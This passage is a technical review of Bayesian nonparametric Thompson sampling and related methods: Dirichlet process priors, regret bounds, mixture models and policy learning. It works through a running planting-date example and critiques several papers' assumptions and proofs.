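Let $p_a$ be the posterior probability that arm $a$ is best. The entropy $-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the best arm. It is at most $\log K$ for $K$ arms, or 1.79 for six. Each round lowers the entropy on average by the information gain $I$. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the expected gains over all rounds add up to at most $\log K$.

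Thompson sampling plays arm $a$ with probability $p_a$, the same probability with which the arm is best. The expected regret of a round is therefore

$$r=\sum_a p_a d_a,\qquad d_a=\mathbb{E}[R_a\mid a\text{ is best}]-\mathbb{E}[R_a],$$

where $R_a$ is the next reward from arm $a$. The difference $d_a$ is large only if knowing that $a$ is best would change the agent's prediction for it. In that case a reward from $a$ is also evidence about which arm is best. For a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian predictive distribution,

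$$d_a\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}_a},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_a$ is the divergence between the prediction for $R_a$ given that $a$ is best and the current prediction. The information gain is at least $\sum_a p_a^2\,\mathrm{KL}_a$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$r^2\le K\sum_a p_a^2d_a^2\le 2\sigma^2K\sum_a p_a^2\,\mathrm{KL}_a\le 2\sigma^2K\,I.$$

Russo and Van Roy call $r^2/I$ the information ratio. Summing over the rounds and using Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the total regret by $\sqrt{T\sum r^2}$, where $\sum r^2$ is at most $2\sigma^2K\log K$ on average.

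With two Bernoulli arms and flat priors, the agent expects a reward of 1/2 from each arm and 2/3 from an arm it knows to be best, so $r=1/6$. The information gain is 0.057 and the ratio is 0.49, which is below the bound of 1 for $\sigma=1/2$ and $K=2$.

The argument uses $\log K$ only as an upper limit on the initial entropy, so a prior that favours some arms gives a smaller bound. With seven planting dates, 10,000 seasons and $\sigma=1/2$, the bound is 261. If the prior gives one date a 90% chance of being best and splits the remaining 10% equally among the others, the entropy falls from 1.95 to 0.50 and the bound to 133.

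### The condition on the predictive distribution

The step from $d_a$ to the divergence requires every arm's predictive distribution to be $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian in every round. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) explicitly assume this in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*. The condition is easy to meet when rewards are Gaussian with known variance and the prior on the mean is Gaussian, because the predictive variance can only shrink as rewards arrive.

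Under a Dirichlet process prior, the predictive variance can grow. Take $F_0=N(0,1)$, which is 1-sub-Gaussian, with $\alpha=2$ and a first reward of 2. The next reward then comes from $N(0,1)$ with probability 2/3 and equals 2 with probability 1/3. Its mean is 2/3 and its variance is

$$\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot4-\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=1.56.$$

After a first reward $x$, the variance is $2/3+2x^2/9$, which exceeds 1 when $|x|>1.22$, or for about 22% of first rewards. A 1-sub-Gaussian distribution has a variance of at most 1, so the condition fails in these cases.

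Strictly, the condition fails after any nonzero first reward. The normal part of the predictive distribution is still centred at 0, but the overall mean has moved to $x/3$, so one tail is slightly too heavy. The failures with a larger variance matter more because they are not just a technicality about extreme rewards.

Vashishtha and Maillard justify the condition with Doss and Sellke's theorem that draws from a Dirichlet process have much smaller tails than the base distribution. The theorem is only about the tails, and a draw that puts nearly half its weight on each of −2 and 2 can have very light tails and still have a variance close to 4. The theorem is also about single draws, while the proof needs a property of their average, the predictive distribution, which always includes the base distribution as a component.

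A larger constant can close the gap. Suppose $F_0=N(0,1)$ and let $M$ be the largest absolute reward so far. Every predictive distribution mixes a standard normal with points between $-M$ and $M$, so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sqrt{1+M^2}$. The sum over rounds then uses the average of $1+M^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$. Under the prior, new values are independent draws from $F_0$. When $\alpha=2$, 10,000 rewards from each of six arms contain only about 105 distinct values on average, and the expected value of $M^2$ is at most $2\log105+2\approx11.3$. The corrected bound is therefore $\sqrt{12.3}\approx3.5$ times the published one, or about 1,630 instead of 464.

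### Rewards between 0 and 1

The problem disappears when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every predictive distribution then lies on $[0,1]$ too, and any such distribution is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=1/2$, whatever the base, the concentration and the rewards so far. For six arms and 10,000 rounds the bound is

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{2\times6\times10{,}000\times\log6}\approx232.$$

*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* removes the factor $\sqrt{\log K}$ and bounds the Bayesian regret by $14\sqrt{KT}$ for any prior. With the same six arms this is about 3,400, and it is smaller than the bound with that factor only when there are more than $10^{170}$ arms. The paper also shows that for some prior no algorithm can have a Bayesian regret below $\sqrt{KT}/20$, which is 12 in the six-arm example. The growth with $T$ is therefore the best possible in general, and Vashishtha's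 thesis calls DPPS provably optimal.

This optimality holds on average over the prior. Since regret is never negative, at most a tenth of the problems drawn from the prior have an expected regret above 2,320. The bound does not determine which problems these are. Every draw from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so the prior gives probability zero to the set of problems with continuous reward distributions. The average would stay the same even if regret on all of those problems were as large as possible.

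Real yields are close to this case, with a spike at zero for failed harvests and a continuous spread above it. DPPS had a simulated regret of 44.6 on the seven planting dates, well below the bound of 261, but the theorem doesn't explain this result. A farmer with one particular set of dates needs a frequentist guarantee.

### The lower bound for a fixed problem

Fan and Glynn's minimum number of plays of an inferior arm, $\log T/D$, is a form of an older result. Lai and Robbins proved it for one-parameter families in 1985, and Burnetas and Katehakis extended it to more general families in 1996. Baudry and colleagues write $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_k,\mu^*)$ for the earlier $D$, the divergence from the arm's true distribution $\nu_k$ to the nearest allowed distribution with a mean above $\mu^*$. Multiplying each inferior arm's minimum number of plays by its gap turns the result into a bound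 on regret. For large $T$, any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem in the class has a regret of at least about

$$\log T\sum_{k:\,\mu_k<\mu^*}\frac{\Delta_k}{\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_k,\mu^*)}.$$

An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if its regret matches this bound.

Consider again the planting date that fails in 40% of seasons and yields 0.6 otherwise, and let the best date have a mean of 0.5. Among all distributions on $[0,1]$ with mean 0.5, the closest to the unreliable date gives 0 with probability 0.20, 0.6 with probability 0.75 and a perfect harvest of 1 with probability 0.05. The divergence is

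$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.75}=0.143.$$

Over 10,000 seasons, $\log T/0.143$ is about 64 plantings on the unreliable date. If the farmer turns each yield into a coin flip, the divergence between the Bernoulli distributions with means 0.36 and 0.5 is only 0.040, so the number of plantings rises to about 230. This agrees with the simulations, in which algorithms that used the yields directly had a large advantage.

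### Why Dirichlet weights match it

After 20 average seasons on the unreliable date, its NPTS list contains eight zeros, twelve rewards of 0.6 and the artificial 1. Adding up the weights of equal rewards gives a Dirichlet(8, 12, 1) vector. More generally, if a fraction $p_i$ of $n$ rewards have the value $x_i$, the Dirichlet density at a weight vector $q$ is roughly proportional to

$$\prod_i q_i^{\,np_i}=e^{\,n\sum_i p_i\log q_i},$$

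which is $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$ times a factor that does not depend on $q$. The density falls so quickly away from $p$ that the closest weight vector with a sufficiently high mean decides how likely a high score is. The probability that the weighted average exceeds $\mu$ is therefore about $e^{-n\mathcal{K}_{\inf}}$.

For the unreliable date and $\mu=0.5$ this gives $e^{-20\times0.143}$, or 5.7%, which is close to the exact probability of 4.9%. The artificial reward matters for this match because the closest alternative distribution puts 5% of its weight on a harvest of 1, which the farmer has never seen.

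The estimate falls to $1/T$ after $\log T/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ plays. From then on the inferior arm is played about once in $T$ rounds, so the number of plays agrees with the lower bound. The divergence in the lower bound is $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, where the agent sees data from $P$ and has to rule out $Q$. Dirichlet weights give the same order, whereas the probability that $n$ rewards drawn from $P$ look like a sample from $Q$ is about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$, with the order reversed.

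An optimal algorithm must also return to the best arm after a bad start. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the other arm's score stays near 0.36. The best arm's first $n$ rewards are all 0 with probability $0.5^n$. After such a start, its score exceeds 0.36 with probability $0.64^n$ in each round, so the agent takes about $1/0.64^n$ rounds to play it again. Multiplying the probability of the bad start by this delay gives $(0.5/0.64)^n$, which shrinks geometrically and sums to about 3.6 rounds over all $n \ge 1$.

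Riou and Honda proved that NPTS satisfies both requirements for all rewards between 0 and 1. Baudry, Suzuki and Honda (2023) later reduced proofs of this kind to a set of conditions on the reward distributions and on the probability of playing each arm. They applied these conditions to Thompson sampling and to Minimum Empirical Divergence, which sets the probability of playing an arm directly from $e^{-n\mathcal{K}_{\inf}}$, computed from the observed rewards.

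The exponential estimate can be quite inaccurate for moderate $n$. Belomestny and colleagues replace it with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\sqrt{2n\mathcal{K}_{\inf}}$. For a date with 8 good harvests in 20 seasons, recorded as 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.6, the exponential estimate is 20% and the normal estimate is 3.6%. The exact probability of exceeding 0.6 is 5.7% under a Beta(9, 12) distribution, which adds one success to the counts, and 2.1% under Beta(8, 13), which adds one failure. They prove that the normal estimate lies between two such probabilities, up to a small relative error, if the lowest and highest rewards both have enough weight.

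This precision improves the regret bound for the version of Thompson sampling that rounds rewards to a grid. The lower-order terms in earlier bounds grew with the number of grid values, and Belomestny and colleagues removed that dependence.

### Unknown upper limits

An agent that knows large rewards are rare, but not how rare, still cannot achieve logarithmic regret, because $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ is zero. Baudry and colleagues therefore look for assumptions weaker than the known upper limit on rewards that NPTS needs, and adapt their data-dependent bonus to each assumption.

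Their general theorem splits the number of plays of inferior arms into two main parts. The first is the number of plays needed to tell the arms apart while the best arm is the leader, the arm with the most plays. The second is the number of comparisons the best arm loses after a bad start before it wins one. A larger bonus increases the first part and reduces the second.

Three versions of Dirichlet sampling differ in how they choose the bonus. Bounded Dirichlet sampling has logarithmic regret for rewards with an upper limit, even if the agent does not know the limit. Quantile Dirichlet sampling truncates the observed rewards and has logarithmic regret even for rewards without an upper limit, provided they meet a mild condition linking their quantiles and means. Robust Dirichlet sampling works for any light-tailed rewards, with regret slightly above logarithmic.

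Maize yields have a physical limit, so a farmer can use NPTS with a generous maximum such as 20 t/ha. The high maximum causes some extra exploration, because a distribution with a given higher mean can stay closer to the data if it includes a rare 20-tonne harvest than if its best harvest is 10 tonnes.

### Risk measures

For a farmer who cares most about bad years, the goal can be a risk measure such as the average over the worst fifth of seasons. The agent draws random weights as before, but scores each arm by the risk measure of the weighted rewards instead of their mean. In the lower bound, $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ likewise becomes the distance to the nearest distribution whose risk value exceeds the best arm's.

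Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, extends the optimality of NPTS to continuous risk measures for rewards in $[0,1]$. Because NPTS has one weight per reward, the error factor in the available probability bound grew like $N^{N/2}$ after $N$ rewards, faster than any exponential. Chang groups the rewards into a fixed number $M$ of bins. The bin weights are again Dirichlet by the merging property, and the error factor is then at most of order $N^{(M-1)/2}$, which the bound's exponential decay outweighs.

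The theorem assumes that rewards have a bounded density, which excludes maize yields because their distribution has a spike at zero. Chang notes that an earlier algorithm by Chang and Tan covers rewards with a known, finite set of values, so a farmer could round the yields and use that algorithm.

Chang's main theorem doesn't require rewards to have an upper limit. It covers sub-Gaussian rewards with a bounded density, including Gaussian rewards. The agent plays each arm once and then weights only the observed rewards, without adding an artificial one. The theorem doesn't hold for the mean or for the average of the worst outcomes.

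Let the best arm have rewards from $N(0.5,1)$ and the other from $N(0,1)$. With probability 7%, the best arm's first reward is below −1, and its score equals that reward in every round until the agent plays it again. Meanwhile the other arm's scores settle near 0. If its rewards are typical, its score falls below −1 with a probability of roughly 1% after four rewards, 0.1% after nine and 0.002% after sixteen. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent has a positive chance of never returning to the best arm, and expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

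Chang argues that the best arm is chosen within finitely many rounds on average because the other arm always has some chance of a low score. The argument would hold if that chance stayed above a fixed positive level, but it shrinks with every reward. Osband and Van Roy demonstrated the same failure for bootstrapping without artificial rewards. The theorem's constant is also useless for the mean, since $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ is zero when the alternatives include every distribution on the real line.

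Chang's simulation with Gaussian arms doesn't show the problem because it uses the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is undefined for a single reward. The result for rewards in $[0,1]$ avoids this problem for measures that increase with every reward, because the artificial 1 always leaves a chance of a high score.

### Guarantees with a proper prior

A proper prior here means a Dirichlet process with $\alpha>0$ under which the observed rewards are possible. Few of the guarantees include one.

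| Algorithm | Rewards | Regret | Proper prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPS (Vashishtha and Maillard) | In $[0,1]$, or unbounded with a larger constant | Bayesian | Yes, with any $\alpha$ |
| Thompson sampling on a grid (Riou and Honda) | In $[0,1]$, rounded to the grid | Frequentist | Yes, a Dirichlet prior on the grid values |
| NPTS (Riou and Honda) | In $[0,1]$ | Frequentist | No, an artificial reward |
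| Dirichlet sampling (Baudry and colleagues) | Unknown limit or light tails | Frequentist | No, a bonus computed from the data |
| NPTS for risk measures (Chang) | In $[0,1]$ with a bounded density | Frequentist | No, an artificial reward |

Belomestny and colleagues prove a related result, though it concerns sampled means rather than regret. They start each arm with a Dirichlet process whose base has equal weights on 0 and 1, and bound how far a sampled mean can exceed the average reward. With 100 rewards, the excess is larger than about 0.12 at most 5% of the time, plus a small correction for the prior. However, a prior with that base gives probability only to rewards of exactly 0 or 1.

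None of these papers gives a frequentist guarantee for DPPS with a continuous base, the version that Vashishtha and Maillard used on the planting dates. Half of a proof for rewards in $[0,1]$ is easy. The prior draw has a mean of at most 1, so an inferior arm's score is at most what it would be if all the prior weight were on a reward of 1. Putting all the weight there gives NPTS with an artificial reward of weight $\alpha$, and a fixed weight does not change the exponent $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ as rewards accumulate.

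The other half of the proof is to show that the best arm recovers quickly enough from a bad start. Recovery takes longer with a uniform base than in NPTS, because a high score requires both a large weight on the prior draw and a prior draw with a mean close to 1. The extra delay seems to grow only polynomially in the number of bad rewards, while the probability of such a start falls exponentially, so the guarantee probably extends to DPPS.

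## Dirichlet process mixtures for smooth reward densities

A farmer who has harvested 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.6 t/ha from one planting date would not be surprised by 5.45 t/ha next year. A Dirichlet process posterior with a uniform base and $\alpha=2$ assigns only 0.6% probability to a yield between 5.35 and 5.55 t/ha, while a Gaussian fitted to the same harvests assigns 17%.

The difference matters little to an agent that compares only means, but it matters if the farmer wants to know how likely a yield is to fall just above a loan's break-even point, to compare the likelihoods of two exact yields, or to count similar harvests as evidence for each other.

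### The mixture model

A Dirichlet process mixture replaces each spike of a draw with a smooth bump. The agent places the Dirichlet process on the parameters of a Gaussian instead of on the rewards:

$$G\sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha,G_0),\qquad (\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)\sim G,\qquad X_i\sim N(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

The base distribution $G_0$ is now a distribution over means and variances. A draw $G$ puts weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$ on parameter pairs, so the reward density is $\sum_k w_k N(x;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$. Escobar and West (1995) used such models to estimate densities. Since $G$ is discrete, several rewards can share a pair, and those that do form a component. The agent does not have to fix the number of components in advance.

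The mean of the mixture is $\sum_k w_k\mu_k$, which is the random mean of a Dirichlet process draw over the component means. Smoothing therefore does not change the mean, although it changes how the agent estimates each $\mu_k$.

This model handles failed harvests poorly because a density gives probability zero to a yield of exactly 0. If a date fails in 40% of seasons, every draw is at a total variation distance of at least 0.4 from the true distribution. A farmer would do better to model the chance of failure separately and use the mixture for the remaining yields.

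### Why the update needs sampling

The counting rule for a Dirichlet process adds a unit of weight at each observed value. In a mixture, the agent can't apply this rule directly because it observes the reward $X_i$ but not the pair $(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$ behind it. If the agent knew which component each reward came from, the update would be simple. The component sizes would act as counts, and each component's mean and variance would have a conjugate Gaussian update.

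Without these labels, the agent has to average over every way of grouping the rewards. As Escobar (1994) explains, Charles Antoniak showed that the posterior is then a mixture of Dirichlet processes. There are 15 groupings of four rewards, 115,975 of ten and about $5\times10^{13}$ of twenty. Gibbs sampling avoids enumerating them by redrawing one label at a time with the others held fixed.

Suppose the farmer's harvests are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.7, in units of 10 t/ha. To keep the arithmetic short, give every component a standard deviation of 0.1 and let $G_0$ be $N(0.5,\,0.3^2)$ for the component means, with $\alpha=2$. Component A holds the two failures and component B holds 0.8. To redraw the label of the last harvest, the sampler removes that harvest from its component and weights each remaining component by its size times its predictive density at 0.7. A new component gets a weight of $\alpha$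 times the prior predictive density at 0.7.

| Component | Weight | Predicted density at 0.7 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 and 0) | 2 | 0.0000007 | 0.000001 | almost 0 |
| B (0.8) | 1 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 55% |
| New | 2 | 1.03 | 2.07 | 45% |

The sampler draws a label with these probabilities. If the harvest joins B, the expected mean of B moves from 0.77 to 0.74, and each of the two good harvests then affects the estimate for the other. The sampler does the same for the other three harvests, which completes one sweep. Successive sweeps give dependent samples whose distribution approaches the posterior over groupings.

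To sample a mean reward, the agent draws each component's parameters from its conjugate posterior given the current grouping. It draws the component weights from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the component sizes and $\alpha$, and the last weight goes to a new component drawn from the prior. It then averages the component means using these weights. The components serve to fit the density, and their number is not a reliable estimate of how many kinds of season there are.

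### A bandit algorithm with one mixture per arm

Urteaga and Wiggins (2018), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm its own Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians. The component means can depend linearly on a context, which is information the agent sees before it acts. After each reward, the sampler needs to update only the mixture for the arm just played. It starts from that arm's previous labels and runs at most ten sweeps.

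They compared the algorithm with an "oracle" version of Thompson sampling that knows how many components each arm has, with a linear Gaussian version and with several neural-network methods. On twelve linear Gaussian problems, where a simple Gaussian model is correct, the mixture's average regret was within about 3% of that model's. The following are average regrets over 1,000 rounds:

| Problem | Mixture | Linear Gaussian | Best neural-network method |
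|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, each a mixture of two Gaussians | 27.5 | 51.2 | 57.0 |
| Three arms with one, two and three components | 44.1 | 65.4 | 78.1 |
| Gaussian rewards with 25% outliers | 100.0 | 142.1 | 130.7 |
| Exponential rewards | 67.9 | 116.4 | 94.2 |
| Cancer drugs, real data | 1392.8 | 1358.6 | 1352.0 |

In the two mixture problems and the outlier problem, the algorithm performed about as well as the oracle. There was no oracle for exponential rewards.

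On the outlier problem, a version of Thompson sampling that wrongly assumed a single Gaussian per arm had 18% higher regret than the mixture. A modest increase is expected because this Gaussian model learns its variance. The standard deviation between runs was 189, so with 500 independent runs, the minimum that Urteaga and Wiggins used, a difference of 18 is only about one and a half standard errors. The linear Gaussian method in the table also learns its variance, but its regret was 42% higher than the mixture's. Part of that gap is probably unrelated to the shape of the rewards, because the method had a different prior and an extra intercept term.

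The simulations also favour the method because the same arm is best in every context in all four simulated problems in the table, so an agent can succeed without learning how the context affects rewards. For example, the linear model cannot represent the mean of the exponential rewards, which is proportional to $1/(x_1+x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the context values. In the drug problem, which has 896 cancer cell lines and seven drugs, no method reliably found the best drug, and the mixture was 2.5% worse than the linear Gaussian model.

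The algorithm also departs from Thompson sampling by using the expected weights instead of drawing them at random, as it does the component means. Suppose the date that fails in 40% of seasons and yields 0.6 otherwise has yields that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both kinds of season. After 25 harvests, the agent's main uncertainty is how often the date fails. The sampled mean has a standard deviation of about 0.06 with random weights but 0.02 with fixed weights. With fixed weights the agent therefore explores too little, like a Gaussian model that assumes a third of the true standard deviation. The comparison with the oracle would not reveal this if, as seems likely, the oracle used the same shortcut. Drawing the weights would take one extra line of code.

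Each round takes up to ten sweeps over the arm's rewards, and each sweep evaluates a density for every reward under each component and a possible new one. With two components and 1,000 rewards, this is up to 30,000 evaluations, compared with 1,000 random weights for a plain Dirichlet process posterior. Limiting the sweeps to five made the program about 2.5 times faster on the mixture problems without noticeably raising regret. A single sweep raised regret by about 70% for exponential rewards. Regret did not vary much for concentrations between 0.01 and 10.

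Urteaga and Wiggins don't prove a regret bound, and their experiments don't include DPPS or NPTS. It is therefore unknown whether smoothing lowers regret compared with these simpler methods. A farmer who cares only about mean yields has little reason to expect much gain from smoothing.

### Reward distributions that vary with the input

A farmer can plant on any day of the season, not only on seven fixed dates, and neighbouring days should have similar yields. Problems like this, with a continuous choice and costly trials, belong to Bayesian optimisation. The usual model is a Gaussian process over the mean reward with Gaussian noise. Zhang, Ren and Peng (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards*, replaced it with the infinite Gaussian process, in which the reward at input $x$ is

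$$y=\beta^\top x+\xi(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \xi(x)\sim\sum_{l=1}^\infty w_l\,\delta_{\xi^{(l)}(x)},\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Each $\xi^{(l)}$ is a curve drawn from a Gaussian process, and the weights come from stick-breaking. One curve might describe yields in good years and another yields in droughts. Each observation is the value of one randomly chosen curve plus noise. The weights are the same for every planting day, but the distance between the curves can change, so the reward distribution can have two peaks in March and one in May.

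The sampler keeps a finite number of curves, which grows like $\log n$ after $n$ observations. In each sweep it

1. draws the heights of every curve at all the inputs tried so far, using only the observations assigned to that curve;
2. redraws the weights by stick-breaking, based on how many observations each curve has;
3. reassigns each observation to a curve, with probability proportional to the curve's weight times the Gaussian density of the observation around it;
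4. redraws the remaining parameters, such as the noise variance and the concentration.

One sweep takes on the order of $n^3\log n$ operations, compared with $n^3$ for fitting an ordinary Gaussian process. With a concentration of 1, the expected number of curves under the prior is about 12 after 100,000 observations, whereas Zhang and colleagues incorrectly state that it is fewer than five.

Their regret analysis uses the total variation distance between the model's reward distributions and the true ones. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, a sampled model's mean $\hat\mu(x)$ differs from the true mean $\mu^*(x)$ by at most $2B$ times this distance, and light tails add only a small correction. Let $\hat x$ be the input with the largest sampled mean and $x^*$ the best input. Then $\hat\mu(\hat x)\ge\hat\mu(x^*)$, and so

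$$\mu^*(x^*)-\mu^*(\hat x)\ \le\ \big[\mu^*(x^*)-\hat\mu(x^*)\big]+\big[\hat\mu(\hat x)-\mu^*(\hat x)\big]\ \le\ 2\max_x|\hat\mu(x)-\mu^*(x)|.$$

Regret therefore vanishes if the sampled distributions converge to the true ones at every input. Zhang and colleagues argue this less directly. They divide by the gap between the best and second-best inputs and treat that gap as a constant, but it shrinks because their proof uses a grid that gets finer over time. The inequality above avoids the division.

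Their theorem gives a regret bound that grows only slightly more slowly than the number of rounds. For one input dimension, a smoothness index of 2 and the exploration rate in their experiments, the best grid gives a bound of about $n^{13/14}$, which increases by a factor of 8.5 when the number of rounds increases tenfold. The theorem does not cover rewards with power-law tails.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm draws a single curve and picks the input where that curve is highest, instead of maximising the sampled mean, which is the weighted average of all the curves. Suppose the good-year curve has weight 0.6, and the unreliable date yields 0.6 on that curve and 0 on the drought curve. A steadier date yields 0.5 on both, so it has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.36. But the algorithm draws the good-year curve 60% of the time and then plants on the unreliable date, however much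 data it has. It loses 0.84 t/ha per season on average, so regret grows in proportion to time. The proof, however, assumes that the agent averages over the curves.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the ordinary Gaussian process's regret that grows in proportion to time, and conclude that their model is better. But the actual regret could be lower than the bound. A Gaussian model can have the wrong shape and still find the right mean, as it does for the unreliable date.

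In the experiments, the infinite Gaussian process had lower regret than methods based on an ordinary Gaussian process on test functions with skewed noise or uneven smoothness. It also did better at tuning neural networks, and in a portfolio problem it overtook the other methods after about 60 rounds. On simpler functions it performed about the same as ordinary Thompson sampling. It took slightly more computing time, for example 2,813 seconds instead of 2,773 on one function. In the one run with plotted weights, a single curve had nearly all the weight for the first 60 of 100 rounds. Drawing one curve is then almost the same as averaging, which may explain why the flaw mattered less than in the farmer's example.

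### When the posterior converges to the wrong answer

A Dirichlet process can also fail inside a larger model even when the algorithm is correct. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) warned in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that even this prior can give inconsistent estimates "if used too aggressively". Inconsistent estimates do not approach the truth as data accumulate. In their companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), they found such failures in "relatively natural settings".

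In a version of their example described in *The second coming of Cauchy*, each observation is $X_i=\theta+\varepsilon_i$. The unknown centre $\theta$ has a normal prior, and the distribution of the errors has a Dirichlet process prior with a Cauchy base. This looks like a cautious model because it allows errors of any shape. But if all the observations differ, the formula for the probability of a sequence under a Dirichlet process depends on $\theta$ only through

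$$\prod_{i=1}^n f_0(X_i-\theta),$$

where $f_0$ is the Cauchy density. The agent therefore learns about $\theta$ exactly as if it had assumed Cauchy errors.

Suppose a planting date has a centre of 5 t/ha, but half its harvests are close to 2 and half close to 8. The errors are then near $-a$ and $a$ with $a=3$. For a candidate centre that is off by $t$, the Cauchy model fits best when

$$\big(1+(a-t)^2\big)\big(1+(a+t)^2\big)=(1+a^2+t^2)^2-4a^2t^2$$

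is smallest. For $a>1$ this happens at $t=\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$, which is $\pm2.83$ here. With enough harvests, the farmer becomes nearly certain that the centre is about 2.2 or 7.8 t/ha, and chance imbalances in the harvests determine which. More data do not help.

In a comment published with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet process is a poor prior for such models because it gives the data an exponentially small likelihood. This happens because repeated values are expected under the prior. Problems can also arise for reasons other than exact ties. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed that for data on the integers, a prior that is consistent on its own can become inconsistent when mixed with a point mass on one distribution.

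A bandit agent with a separate Dirichlet process for each arm avoids the location problem because it observes draws from the unknown distribution directly, so the data eventually outweigh the base distribution. In the location model, the agent can compute an error only after guessing $\theta$, so the base distribution keeps influencing $\theta$ no matter how many observations the agent makes. A farmer who models yield as a date effect plus a weather error and puts the Dirichlet process on the error may have the same problem.

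Mixture models also have unobserved parts, so direct observation does not protect them. Their Gaussian components give every draw a density, so exact ties are not needed. Urteaga and Wiggins cite proofs that the posterior for a Gaussian mixture converges to the true density for a wide class of continuous distributions. Those proofs concern the density of rewards drawn independently from one distribution, so they do not automatically cover an added parameter such as $\theta$, or rewards that an agent collects by choosing its own actions.

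## Rewards that depend on context or on later steps

In a bandit problem, the best planting date is the same for every field, and one season's choice has no effect on the next. In practice, the best date may depend on the soil, and this year's crop may exhaust the field for next year. With two kinds of soil, the farmer could keep a separate Dirichlet process for each combination of soil and date. If the soil were instead described by a continuous measure such as depth, almost every record would be the only one for its combination.

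The alternative is a single Dirichlet process over the joint distribution of situation, action and outcome. Each observation is a triple such as (40 cm, day 87, 3.1 t/ha). The update rule and the sampling formula stay the same, because neither requires the observations to be single numbers. Any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution also has a posterior, which the agent samples by drawing a joint distribution and computing the quantity from it.

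A draw contains no outcomes for a soil depth that appears in neither the records nor the prior points, so something else, such as a limited set of simple rules or a neural network, has to connect similar situations.

### The best rule from recorded data

Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, uses this approach to decide who should receive a treatment, based on a finished experiment. Person $i$ has characteristics $X_i$, received the treatment ($T_i=1$) or not ($T_i=0$), and had outcome $Y_i$. A rule $G$ is the set of characteristics for which people get the treatment. Its welfare is the average gain over treating nobody. To compute it, Ye turns each person's outcome into a contribution,

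$$g_i=\frac{Y_i}{e(X_i)}\ \text{ for a treated person},\qquad g_i=-\frac{Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}\ \text{ for an untreated one},$$

where $e(X_i)$ is the known probability of treatment in the experiment. Dividing by the probability of ending up in the person's group corrects for unequal group sizes. The welfare of $G$ is the average contribution, with people outside $G$ counted as zero.

The default version uses the Bayesian bootstrap. For each draw, the computer

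1. draws Dir$(1,\dots,1)$ weights for the records;
2. finds the rule with the highest weighted welfare in a chosen class, such as all linear rules;
3. stores the rule and its welfare.

Suppose a coin flip decided whether each of four farmers planted early or late, and the "treatment" is planting late. Dividing each yield by the probability, 1/2, doubles it.

| Soil | Date | Yield (t/ha) | Contribution | Weight in one draw | Product |
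|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | Late | 4 | +8 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| Sandy | Early | 3 | −6 | 0.4 | −2.4 |
| Clay | Late | 3 | +6 | 0.3 | +1.8 |
| Clay | Early | 5 | −10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

With equal weights, the best rule is to plant late only on sandy soil, which gains 0.5 t/ha. In this draw, the best rule is to plant late only on clay, which gains 0.8 t/ha. Over many draws, planting late does better on sandy soil 57% of the time and on clay 38% of the time, so the four records give little evidence about which rule is best.

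Ye reports the median and a credible interval for the welfare of the best rule. The draws also give the probability that a proposed rule is optimal, or that every optimal rule stays within a budget. To compare two classes of rules, Ye counts the draws in which the best rule of one class beats the best rule of the other.

Ye compared linear rules with decision trees of depth two, using 1,000 draws for each analysis. In a US job-training experiment with 9,223 people, the rules used education and previous earnings. Trees had higher optimal welfare in 94.8% of draws, or 91.9% after subtracting a treatment cost of $774 per person. In an experiment with bednet subsidies for 1,098 Kenyan households, trees had higher optimal welfare in 91.6% of draws, but the gain was small.

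These percentages probably overstate the case for trees, because a more flexible class can fit the random weights in each draw more closely. If one class contains all the rules of another, it wins or ties in every draw, even if its extra rules are useless. Depth-two trees don't contain the linear rules, but they are more flexible with two characteristics. Ye proves that the comparison picks the better class as data accumulate if the two differ in true welfare. If they are equally good, Ye proves only that the difference shrinks to zero, so one class could still win in most draws.

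The welfare estimates have a similar bias. In the job-training data, the welfare of the best rule under equal weights fell between the 13th and 34th percentiles of the posterior, and Ye suggests that the equal-weights estimate may be too low. But the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so the posterior mean cannot be below the equal-weights estimate, whatever the true welfare is. In the four-farmer example, the posterior mean is 1.7 t/ha and the equal-weights estimate is 0.5 t/ha. By the same inequality, the equal-weights estimate is too high on average over repeated experiments, so the posterior mean is too high by at least as much.

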